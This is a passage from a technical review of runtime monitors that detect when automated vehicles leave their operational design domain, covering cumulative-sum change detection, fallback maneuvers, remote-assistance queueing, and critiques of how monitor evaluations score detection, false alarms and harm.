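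The simplest rule compares each reading with a limit and forgets the earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe how the statistician E. S. Page improved on it by adding up evidence over time. For each reading *x*, let *L*(*x*) be the probability density of *x* after the change divided by its density before the change. Page's cumulative sum starts at *W*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and follows

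*W*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = max(0, *W*<sub>*n*</sub> + log *L*(*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub>)).

The rule raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. Ordinary readings lower *W* on average, but it never falls below zero, so a long dry spell can't build up a negative sum that would delay the alarm when rain starts.

Suppose a spray sensor's readings average 0 inside the domain and 1 outside it, and vary randomly around the average with a standard deviation of 1. Then log *L*(*x*) = *x* − 0.5. In the run below, the car leaves its domain just before reading 6.

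| Reading | Value | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes at reading 8, and with a threshold of 3, it comes at reading 10. A rule that raised an alarm whenever any single reading exceeded 1.3 would also have detected the exit at reading 8, but only after a false alarm at reading 3.

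How good a rule is depends on how one measures delay. Albert Shiryaev assumed that the probability of a change at each moment is known, and looked for the smallest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. Gary Lorden assumed nothing about when the change would come. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he set a minimum average time to a false alarm and then minimized the expected delay in the worst case, across every possible moment of change and every possible history of readings. In 1971 he showed that Page's rule approaches the best possible result as false alarms become rarer, and later work proved the rule exactly optimal by his criterion.

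Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure that takes the worst moment of change but averages over the readings before it. According to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), Pollak's measure assumes that whatever causes the change is independent of the readings, which holds for rain. For Page's rule, Lorden's and Pollak's measures give the same result. The delay is longest when the sum is zero at the moment of change, so testers can measure the worst case by starting the monitor fresh after the exit has begun.

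When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly log(*γ*) / *D* readings, where *γ* is the average number of readings between false alarms and *D* is the average amount each reading adds to the sum after the change. In the spray example, *D* is 0.5. If the readings moved only half as far when the car left its domain, *D* would be 0.125. At 20 independent readings a second, the delays would be as follows.

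| Average time between false alarms | Clear signal (*D* = 0.5) | Faint signal (*D* = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 s | 4.5 s |
| 100 hours | 1.6 s | 6.3 s |

Reducing false alarms a hundredfold delays the alarm by about half a second with the clear signal, during which a vehicle at 130 km/h travels 17 meters. With the faint signal, the delay is 1.8 seconds, or 67 meters. Engineers cannot avoid this tradeoff for a given signal, but they can shorten the delay by finding a better signal, which matters much more here than the choice of threshold.

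A forecast can also shorten the delay. In Shiryaev's version, the denominator becomes *D* + |log(1 − *ρ*)|, where *ρ* is the probability that the change happens at the next reading if it has not happened yet. If a forecast raises *ρ* from 1% to 10%, the delay falls by about 16% with the clear signal and by about 61% with a very faint one (*D* = 0.05), so forecasts help more when the sensor signal is weaker.

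The formulas assume that engineers know both distributions, but nobody can list everything that might lie outside a car's domain. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a test that needs only examples of normal operation. It ranks each new reading by how strange it is compared with those examples, then uses the ranks to simulate a series of fair bets that strange readings will keep coming. If nothing has changed, the winnings rarely grow large. If the alarm is raised only when the winnings reach 1,000 times the stake, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the test runs.

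That guarantee holds only if the order of normal readings carries no information. Video doesn't meet this condition, because neighboring frames look alike. The team that simulated the rain noted that with correlated frames the winnings climb even in normal driving. One of their detectors therefore bets only on the last 5 to 20 frames, but this gives up the guarantee, so they had to set the threshold by trial. With a window of 10 frames, raising the threshold from 12 to 14 removed the only false alarm in 108 normal runs and increased the average delay from 14.4 to 17.8 frames. If each run lasted seven seconds, like the one illustrated in the paper, the 108 runs add up to less than 13 minutes. Having no false alarms in that time is evidence only that the rate is below about 14 an hour.

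Delays also need to be expressed in time or distance. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied three variants of Page's rule to the errors of software that predicts where other vehicles will go, and measured worst-case average delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples. At ten samples a second, the shortest and longest delays would differ by half a second. At two samples a second, they would differ by 2.5 seconds, or 90 meters at 130 km/h.

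### Three alarms in a row

Many engineers use a simpler method, ignoring an alarm until the monitor has repeated it several times. Suppose a monitor makes ten independent decisions a second and wrongly reports an exit in 5% of them. The table compares acting on every report with waiting for three in a row. It covers a clear exit, which the monitor detects in 90% of its decisions, and a faint one, which it detects in 50%.

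| | One report | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | 1,800 | 4.3 |
| Clear exit: average decisions until the alarm | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Clear exit: no alarm within one second | below 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Faint exit: average decisions until the alarm | 2 | 14 |
| Faint exit: no alarm within one second | 0.1% | 49% |

The rule removes more than 99% of the false alarms and delays the alarm by a quarter of a second on clear exits. It performs much worse on faint exits, because a single decision that detects no exit resets the count to zero. Page's sum drops only a little after such a reading, so it works better for exits that show intermittently.

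The large reduction in false alarms also depends on the decisions being independent. The ten-second run of false alarms in low sun from the earlier example contains a hundred consecutive reports, so the rule does not remove it. To filter out that run, the monitor would have to wait more than ten seconds, during which the car travels over 361 meters. Engineers who test a persistence rule on shuffled frames will therefore overestimate how much it reduces false alarms on the road.

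Some waiting makes sense regardless of the sensor. Vreeswijk and colleagues argue that a momentary violation of the specification should not trigger an MRM, and suggest writing a duration into the specification. For example, an exit might begin only after visibility has been too low for five seconds. The confirmation time then becomes part of the definition of an exit and no longer counts as detection delay. The measured delay could be zero even though the car had driven 181 meters through fog, so evaluators should start timing when the condition begins.

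### What each fallback can tolerate

A monitor's acceptable detection delay depends on what follows the alarm. The table again uses the motorway speed of 130 km/h, with illustrative durations for each fallback.

| Fallback | Road it needs | Tolerable delay, warning at 250 m | Tolerable delay, warning at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² | 203 m | 1.3 s | 22 s |
| Stop in lane at 4 m/s² | 163 m | 2.4 s | 23 s |
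| Pull over (5 s to change lanes, then stop) | 344 m | none | 18 s |
| Handover (10 s, then stop) | 524 m | none | 13 s |
| Remote assistance at full speed (30 s, then stop) | 1,246 m | none | none |

Stopping in the lane tolerates the most delay but leaves the car in the worst place. Vreeswijk and colleagues rank the maneuvers by preference, based on a planned international standard. The car should reach the shoulder or a parking place if it can, and otherwise the slowest lane. If it cannot change lanes, it should stop gradually in its own, and if it can no longer follow the lane, it should brake in a straight line. A late alarm often rules out the better options, so it can make the stop more dangerous even when the car stops in time.

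According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the risk to a car stopped on a hard shoulder is only slightly above the accepted level, so a remote operator can leave it there and decide later. If the car has stopped in a traffic lane, the operator has to decide whether to move it slowly to the shoulder, outside its operating domain, and may have only unacceptable options. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* had earlier simulated an urban road with another vehicle behind and concluded that, under its assumptions, braking in a straight line could be unsafe.

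If the car brakes gently to 80 km/h during the ten seconds a person has to get ready, detection, handover and stop together take about 404 meters instead of 596. A car that continues at restricted speed must still be able to see and steer, so slowing down helps in heavy rain but not if mud has covered the cameras. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, the capabilities a vehicle must retain after a fault depend on whether it has to keep driving or only reach a stop.

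### How a graded response allows an earlier alarm

Gentle slowing needs 203 meters of road, compared with 163 for a firm stop, so it is useful only if it starts early. It can start early because a needless slowdown does little harm. In the earlier motorway example, the threshold for slowing was a probability of about 0.02% that the vehicle would leave its operating domain, and the threshold for stopping was 0.5%.

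Page's sum converts this difference into time. The stopping threshold requires odds 25 times as high as the slowdown threshold, and log 25 is about 3.2. With the clear spray signal, each reading adds 0.5 on average, so the slowdown can begin about 6.4 readings before the stop. At 20 independent readings a second, that is a third of a second, or 12 meters. But if neighboring frames are so alike that the car gets only one independent reading a second, it is 6.4 seconds, or 232 meters, almost the whole assumed sensor range.

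Engineers cannot lower the threshold as far as this suggests. If only one slowdown in 5,000 were justified and the car left its domain once in 100 hours, it would slow down needlessly about 50 times an hour. Passengers would not tolerate that, and drivers behind would overtake in the spray. The calculation also assumes that slowing removes nearly all the harm of the exit. If it removes only half, the threshold doubles. In practice, engineers will probably base the threshold for slowing on what passengers tolerate and the threshold for stopping on the risk of a crash.

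### Why remote assistance needs a queue model

A handover involves one person per car, but remote assistants serve a whole fleet, so the wait for help depends on how many other cars have requested it, and false alarms add to those requests. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once per 397 hours. A monitor with 0.36 false alarms an hour would generate about 143 times as many requests. If staff grew in proportion, the country would need about 2.7 million operators.

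The same calculation applies to real fleets, which are smaller. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 robotaxis. If each request took five minutes, 70 assistants could handle 840 an hour. If each of the 3,000 cars sent 0.36 false alarms an hour, the assistants would receive 1,080, more than they could handle. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven companies that answered US Senator Markey's inquiry disclosed how often assistants intervene, so it is unknown how close actual operations come to this limit. Markey's office (2026) also found that connection delays vary between companies, and that each company decides for itself how much delay is unsafe.

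Assistants can have a low average workload over a day and still leave cars waiting a long time in the worst hours. Suppose 40 assistants each handle a request in one minute, so together they can answer 2,400 an hour, and the fleet normally sends 800. If a storm raises the number to 4,000, the backlog grows by 1,600 an hour, and after one hour a car that asks for help waits 40 minutes. If requests then drop back to 800, the assistants need another hour to clear the queue. Over the whole day, they are busy only 39% of the time.

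Requests also cluster because cars in the same area meet the same conditions. When a power outage in San Francisco darkened traffic signals, it caused a spike in requests and a backlog, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Stopped cars can also block each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that assistants may have to free particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

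*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) calculates how many assistants a center needs when work arrives in batches. One car's request creates a batch of tasks because several assistants judge simulated versions of what might happen next. The same mathematics applies when many cars ask for help at once. The number of assistants needed grows more slowly than the number of batches but in direct proportion to the batch size. A planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will hire too few assistants.

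Their rough approximation shows the size of the effect. If 800 requests arrive singly each hour and each takes one minute, about 13 assistants are busy on average, and 25 are enough to keep the chance of a queue near 0.1%. If the same requests arrive in groups of 20, the center needs about 50 assistants, so the 40 in the example would be too few even on an ordinary day. Daw and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail when batches are rare, so 50 is only a guide.

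Time spent waiting for an assistant counts toward the fallback's duration, and evaluators can't put a firm upper limit on it. The car must therefore be able to stop before the hazard without help, and an assistant can only improve on that. The car must also be able to stop by itself after an assistant has answered. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that if the connection fails while an assistant is guiding the car through roadworks outside its domain, the car must still be able to carry out its own minimal risk maneuver there. Its driving system may not be able to, because it wasn't designed for those conditions. The paper therefore proposes a separate system for the maneuver and would permit remote operation only where that system works.

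## Experiments on labeled images and recorded drives

The calculations so far took a monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate as given. Evaluators usually estimate both by running the monitor on images or recorded drives that someone has already labeled with the right answers. These tests are inexpensive, and evaluators can test every monitor on exactly the same fog. But an alarm can't change what happens in a recording, so the tests cannot show whether a fallback would have worked. Their results also depend heavily on what the evaluators count.

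### Common scores and what they hide

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 short clips, 100 of which show a vehicle outside its domain. A monitor raises an alarm on 90 of these and on 45 of the other 900. Its recall, the share of exits it catches, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 135, or 67%. Precision falls when exits are rarer, as the earlier calculations showed.

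Most monitors compute a score for each clip and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen exit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary clip, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evaluators also often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the monitor catches 95% of exits.

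Both figures can mislead. For example, monitor A might score 80% of exits above every ordinary clip but fail to distinguish the other 20% from ordinary clips. Monitor B might score every exit above 90% of ordinary clips and below the remaining 10%.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 75% | 10% |
| Exits caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 80% | 0% |

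To get from 80% to 95% detection, monitor A has to catch three quarters of the exits it cannot recognize, which means raising an alarm on three quarters of all ordinary clips. A therefore looks much worse than B at 95% detection, but it is far more useful on the road, because B catches nothing until it raises alarms on a tenth of ordinary driving. Evaluators would learn more by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate for the vehicle and reporting recall at that rate. This takes a lot of ordinary driving, though, because even zero false alarms on 900 independent clips would only support a claim that the rate is below about 0.3%.

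Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the average harm from those inputs, or in the simplest case their error rate. If a network is wrong on 20% of images, a monitor that rejects images at random leaves the selective risk at 20% however many it rejects, so chance performance is easy to spot. Guerin and colleagues object that neither score accounts for the harm that a wrong rejection can cause.

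### Frames, recordings and events

Suppose a monitor makes one decision a second on a ten-minute recorded drive. Visibility falls below the permitted limit after eight minutes and recovers a minute later. The monitor raises a two-second alarm in the second minute, a one-second alarm eight seconds before the exit, and a continuous alarm from 20 seconds after the exit until visibility recovers.

| Scoring | Exit detection | False alarms |
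|---|---|---|
| Per frame | 40 of 60 frames (67%) | 3 of 540 frames (0.6%) |
| Per recording | 1 of 1 | none |
| Per event, alarm must start between 5 s before and 10 s after the exit | 0 of 1 | 2 |
| Per event, alarm must start between 10 s before and 10 s after the exit | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The per-recording score is perfect because the drive contains an exit and the monitor raised an alarm at some point in the drive. The two per-event scores differ only in how early an alarm can come and still count, and this determines whether the monitor fails or succeeds.

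Evaluators should therefore fix the rules for matching alarms to exits before they see any results. The latest useful alarm follows from the time budget, and the earliest depends on how far ahead the monitor could have detected the exit. At 130 km/h, a car that can detect fog 250 meters ahead has about seven seconds of warning, so an alarm ten seconds before the fog was probably a reaction to something else. An alarm should match an exit only if it starts between these limits. Otherwise, a monitor that switched its alarm on at the start of a drive and left it on would catch every exit with only one false alarm. Alarms separated by a short gap should count as one, since the vehicle would still be carrying out its fallback.

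Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, scored each recording as a whole. They tested monitors on a small rover that follows a track of colored tape at up to 0.4 meters a second. Their most successful monitor on the rover gives the driving network each camera image and then its mirror image. A reliable network should steer equally far in the opposite direction on the mirror image, so the monitor measures how far the steering differs from that. They set the alarm threshold 10% above the highest value from seven normal laps, or about four minutes of driving.

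A normal lap with at least one alarm counted as one false alarm. A recording that ended with the rover off the track counted as one hit or one miss. The mirror monitor caught 35% of the departures that followed corrupted camera images on one circuit and 65% on the other. It caught every departure by a deliberately faulty driving network. It raised no false alarms on the first circuit. On the second, it raised false alarms on three of the 35 normal laps, which lasted about 14 minutes in total, so the rate was about 13 an hour.

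Ayerdi and colleagues suspect that the monitor did better on the faulty networks because it had longer to react. The rover left the track an average of five to seven seconds after the images became corrupted, but stayed on it for 20 to 40 seconds with the faulty networks. The length of a recording therefore affects the score. The recordings with corrupted images also began with about 20 seconds of normal driving, and the scoring rule, read literally, would credit an alarm raised in that time. The team marked the frame where each disturbance began, so an evaluator could exclude such alarms.

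The team also tested the monitors on recordings of a simulated car. Each recording contained several departures, so they scored every departure separately and required an alarm in the stretch of driving just before it. They left out departures that followed fewer than 100 frames on the road. Some minimum is reasonable, but these departures leave the least time for a warning, so excluding them probably raises recall. The paper describes 100 frames as roughly three or four seconds, but at its stated rate of ten frames a second they would last ten seconds. A matching window needs to be stated in seconds so that it can be compared with the time the fallback takes.

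The monitors ranked differently in the simulator. SelfOracle, an older monitor, uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. The best version of SelfOracle caught all 65 departures that bad weather caused in the simulator, while the mirror monitor caught 54%. On the rover, the same version caught only about 10% of the departures that followed corrupted images, so an engineer who had seen only one of these tests would have picked the wrong monitor for the other vehicle.

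The simulator test with faulty networks had 180 departures and, judging from the reported false-alarm rates, only ten normal stretches. With so few normal stretches, a monitor that raised alarms at random would get an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.947. The mirror monitor got 0.953. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.544, which is also close to chance.

### Measuring harm and lost service

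Counting hits and false alarms treats every error as equally bad. The three measures that Guerin and colleagues defined, safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, can reflect differences in harm. They are averages of a safety return, which adds up how safe the vehicle is from a given moment to the end of the trip, and a mission return, which adds up how much progress it makes.

Let *S*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the safety return after input *x* without a monitor, *S*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) the return with the monitor, and *S*\*(*x*) the return if the network never made a mistake. Let *M*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) and *M*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) be the mission returns without and with the monitor. On a test set of *n* inputs, the measures are

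Safety gain = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) − *S*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)]

Residual hazard = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*\*(*x*) − *S*<sub>m</sub>(*x*)]

Availability cost = (1/*n*) Σ [*M*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) − *M*<sub>m</sub>(*x*)].

These averages describe real driving only if the test set contains each condition as often as the road does.

Nobody can compute the true returns for a recorded image, because that would require knowing how the rest of the trip would have gone. For a simple classifier, Guerin and colleagues replace them with zeros and ones. The safety return is 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor is silent, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. The difference *S*<sub>m</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub> is then 1 only when the network is wrong and the monitor notices, so the safety gain is the share of images that are caught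 errors. If *e* is the network's error rate,

safety gain = *e* × recall

residual hazard = *e* × miss rate

availability cost = (1 − *e*) × false-alarm rate.

Under these assumptions, the measures contain the same information as the ordinary scores. They add information when the returns reflect real consequences. Guerin and colleagues give the example of road signs, where mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is much worse than mistaking a limit of 30 for one of 20. Suppose a network makes 95 mild mistakes, each with a harm of 0.01, and misreads five stop signs, each with a harm of 1. A monitor that catches 90 of the mild mistakes and no stop signs has a recall of 90% but removes only 15% of the harm. A monitor that catches all five stop signs and 20 of the mild mistakes has a recall of 25% but removes 87% of the harm.

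The simple version also leaves out the service lost to correct alarms. A vehicle that stops for a good reason has still stopped, so passengers lose service to both correct and false alarms.

Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 79% of the original test images correctly. They built two monitors to detect unusual images, one using the network's own features and the other using those of a separate autoencoder. They set both thresholds so that each monitor would reject 30% of the training images, then changed the brightness of the 10,000 test images. The table gives the monitors' results, measured against the network's errors. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

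| | Autoencoder monitor | Classifier-feature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.184 | 0.074 |
| Residual hazard | 0.140 | 0.251 |
| Availability cost | 0.304 | 0.154 |
| Errors caught | 57% | 23% |
| Correct answers rejected | 45% | 23% |

The classifier-feature monitor rejected wrong and right answers at the same rate, so it did no better than chance. Its smaller loss of availability is not an advantage, since any monitor can reduce that loss by rejecting fewer images at random. The autoencoder monitor did better than chance but rejected almost half of the correct answers.

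They then scored the same monitors on whether they detected the images with changed brightness. The autoencoder monitor now had a much higher safety gain than the other. It had also led under the first scoring, so this small test does not by itself show that the scoring method can reverse the order of monitors, although the order did change in the larger comparison described earlier. Scoring by changed brightness also does not depend on the network. If engineers replaced the network with one that read darkened images perfectly, the monitor's score would stay the same, but all its alarms would be needless.

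Another of their tests used labeled aerial images for a drone making an emergency landing. A network proposes landing zones, and a monitor checks each zone in finer detail and rejects those that contain roads or buildings. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each zone was scored separately, but about a third when the score was based on where the drone would finally land. The second figure is lower because rejecting a safe zone can leave the drone with no better option than opening its parachute where it is. A false alarm that forces a car to stop in a tunnel creates a similar risk.

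### Stacked monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to compare ODD, out-of-distribution and model-scope monitors, alone and in combination. Their network detects the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. Many studies require only 50% overlap, a threshold that would probably have reduced both the hazard and the number of errors for the monitors to catch.

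Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of images. In the table, the last three columns are calculated from the published measures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
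| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

All three monitors together caught about half of the errors. Dario and colleagues see the nearly additive gains as evidence that the three kinds complement each other, but three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors and have nearly additive gains. The error rate among accepted images is a harder test, and it fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. When the out-of-distribution monitor was added to the other two, about 18% of the additional images it rejected contained errors. That was the same share as among the images the other two had accepted, so on this test set it contributed no more than random rejection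 would have.

The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the specified limits. Its result is less of a failure than it looks, because it was not meant to predict errors. The network was wrong on 22% of the images the monitor rejected and 19.6% of those it accepted, so the network's reliable domain seems to extend well beyond the written limits, at least for position and attitude.

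Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with blur, noise, fog and excess brightness, each at three strengths. The out-of-distribution monitor now caught nearly all the errors in many conditions, but often by rejecting nearly every image. With the weakest noise, the network got 68% of the images right, and the monitor rejected practically all of those. In medium fog, the network got 74% of the images right. The monitor rejected 79% of those and 76% of the images the network got wrong. With medium frosted blur, the monitor caught only 16% of the errors. The model-scope monitor rejected far fewer images but caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise.

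Every alarm on a fog image is correct under the written ODD, which requires clear weather, but most of these alarms are false when scored against the network's errors. The ODD monitor could not detect the fog, because the dataset contained no weather information.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because they expect such images to be rare. This is plausible for sensor noise, but less so for fog if a robotaxi operates in a city where fog is common. They also conclude that these monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

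### A monitor tested only inside its domain

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used an object detector's errors to define the ODD. They took 8,753 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes labeled by weather, road type and time of day, and noted where the detector missed an object. Their fuzzy monitor groups the images around typical examples, and an image can belong partly to a group. It linked two of the ten groups to unreliable detection, one of dark city streets on clear nights and the other of certain overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the ODD.

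They then tested the fuzzy monitor on held-out images, using only the 87% that were inside the new ODD. This test measures how well the monitor finds remaining errors in permitted conditions. They assume that a separate monitor detects exits from the ODD, so their results do not cover missed exits.

The detector still missed an object in about 41% of these images. The fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of those cases and rejected about 2.5% of the images without a miss. Salvi and colleagues separately counted the misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The published measures imply about eleven such images, and the fuzzy monitor caught none. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as 24%. A neural-network monitor in the same test caught about 85% of these dangerous misses but rejected 77% of the harmless images.

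Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the ODD, which was chosen for reliability and so left little room for improvement. This explains the result for dangerous misses, which were rare, but not for ordinary misses. They also consider the monitor effective because it hardly reduces availability, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would preserve availability too. The results are also inconsistent across monitors. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same images, but the published totals for ordinary misses range from 0.40 to 0.47.

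Single images also can't show whether a car is missed several times in a row. The tracking software in their example loses a stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Without consecutive images, Salvi and colleagues had to treat every missed car in the vehicle's path as dangerous.

### Vision-language models as ODD sensors

The BDD100K labels are coarse, but a written ODD may depend on much finer distinctions, such as light versus heavy rain or a particular kind of road marking. The "ODD sensor" test by Ünal and colleagues, a Volkswagen-led team, covers such distinctions with ten images for each of 232 concepts. Of these concepts, 96 describe scenery, 55 road markings, 42 conditions that can cause trouble (such as signs that are hard to read), 27 traffic signs and 12 weather.

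The wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice between the two best models. Given a plain list of all the concepts, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized 40% of the labeled ones. When Ünal and colleagues divided the task among five expert roles and prescribed the reasoning steps for each, it recognized 73%, but the instructions for each image became about 18 times as long. With these longer instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognized 73%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 67% and the smaller Molmo-72B 45%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

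The test was also fairly easy. The images show their concepts clearly, mostly in daylight, and the team chose the best instructions on the same images it used for the comparison. The weather results come from only 120 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The three best models scored between 69% and 77% on weather, which is too close to rank them.

Each image has only one label, so evaluators can measure only recall and cannot check a model's other reports. A model that listed all 232 concepts for every image would reach 100% recall. To measure false alarms, evaluators would need images that are also labeled with the concepts they lack.

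False alarms could be frequent even if the model judges each condition accurately. If an ODD excludes 20 conditions and the model wrongly reports each of them in 1% of images, independently of the others, it would report at least one excluded condition in about 18% of images that contain none of them.

Ünal and colleagues ran a second test on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images in which people have marked every object of certain kinds. The models had to name and locate the objects, so reporting an object that wasn't in the image counted as an error.

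| Model | Recall | Precision | False reports per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 82% | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 80% | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 71% | 40 |
| Molmo-72B | 94% | 46% | 110 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Molmo-72B has higher recall than GPT-4o, but more than half of the objects it reports do not exist. Precision alone does not give a monitor's false-alarm rate, which also depends on how many of the false reports concern something the ODD excludes and how often they occur in ordinary driving. All the models scored higher here than on the 232 concepts, which Ünal and colleagues attribute mainly to the object types being broader and more common.

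They consider a recall of 73% too low for an on-board sensor and suggest using the models offline, for example to check a route in advance, with people reviewing the results.

### Disengagements as labels

Test drives on public roads seem to offer more realistic labels than image collections. A disengagement occurs when the system gives up control or the test driver takes over, and companies that test in California have to report them. A monitor that predicted disengagements ten seconds ahead might seem to predict exits.

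But a disengagement records a decision to disengage, and the vehicle may or may not have been outside its reliable domain at the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, which the system starts after detecting a fault or danger, from active ones. Passive disengagements come from the vehicle's existing monitor, so a new monitor could score perfectly on them by copying the existing one, even though it would miss the same exits.

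Drivers' decisions to take over are weak evidence of whether the car could have handled the situation. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements, because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or because they did not trust the car enough. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) found the same motives in interviews with Tesla users. One driver, describing a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, said of the car's intentions that "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out." Taking over in that situation is sensible, but it leaves no evidence of whether the car would have managed the turn.

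Suppose drivers start 800 of 1,000 disengagements, and half of those 800 are needless. If the 200 that the system starts are all justified, 600 of the 1,000 labels mark true exits. A perfect monitor would have a measured recall of 60%, and a monitor that had learned to predict when drivers get nervous could score higher. The labels also leave out exits that the driver did not notice. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* adds that the quality of human supervision changes as the system improves, so evaluators cannot correct for a fixed error rate.

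The disengagement reports contain little to help sort the true exits from the rest. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), they do not record the type of road, and companies differ in what they report. The disengagement rate can also fall because drivers have come to trust the vehicle, even if the software has not changed. A study cited in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* tried to turn the reports into simulated test scenarios and found that many lacked enough information to reconstruct what had happened. Disengagements are also becoming rare. The lowest rate any company achieved in California in 2019 was 76 per million miles, and at that rate it would take nearly four million miles to collect 300 of them.

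*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) counts a failure when the driving model's speed or steering angle is off by more than a set threshold, rather than relying on the driver's judgment. It trains a second network to predict these failures. The evaluation measures how many failures the car would avoid if a person drove for a given share of the time, from 1% to 100%, and compares the result with alerts at regular intervals. This is close to coverage and selective risk, and the comparison with regular alerts shows whether the predictor does better than a timer.

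However, the share of manual driving does not show how often the person has to take over. A quarter of an hour-long trip could be one 15-minute stretch or 900 separate one-second takeovers, which nobody could manage. What counts as failure also depends on the threshold. The study used three thresholds and trained a separate predictor for each, so the same roads have three reference truths.

For exits from the written ODD, an independent instrument such as a rain gauge gives better labels. Exits from the reliable domain are harder to label because someone has to establish what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, and the recording contains only what happened after the takeover.

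## Simulations in which the alarm changes what the vehicle does

A recorded drive ends the same way whether or not the monitor raises an alarm, but in a simulator the alarm can start a fallback and the evaluator can see what follows. This matters most for path-planning software, because the recorded car never drives the planned path. In the RiskMonitor tests described earlier, the plans of four such programs entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, according to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The recordings can't show whether a car controlled by these programs would have crashed or corrected its path a moment later.

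### Running every scenario twice

In the basic design, the evaluator runs each scenario twice from exactly the same simulator state, first without the monitor and then with the monitor connected to the fallback. The table shows invented results for 1,000 scenarios.

| | No crash with the monitor | Crash with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Crash without the monitor | 30 | 20 |
| No crash without the monitor | 942 | 8 |

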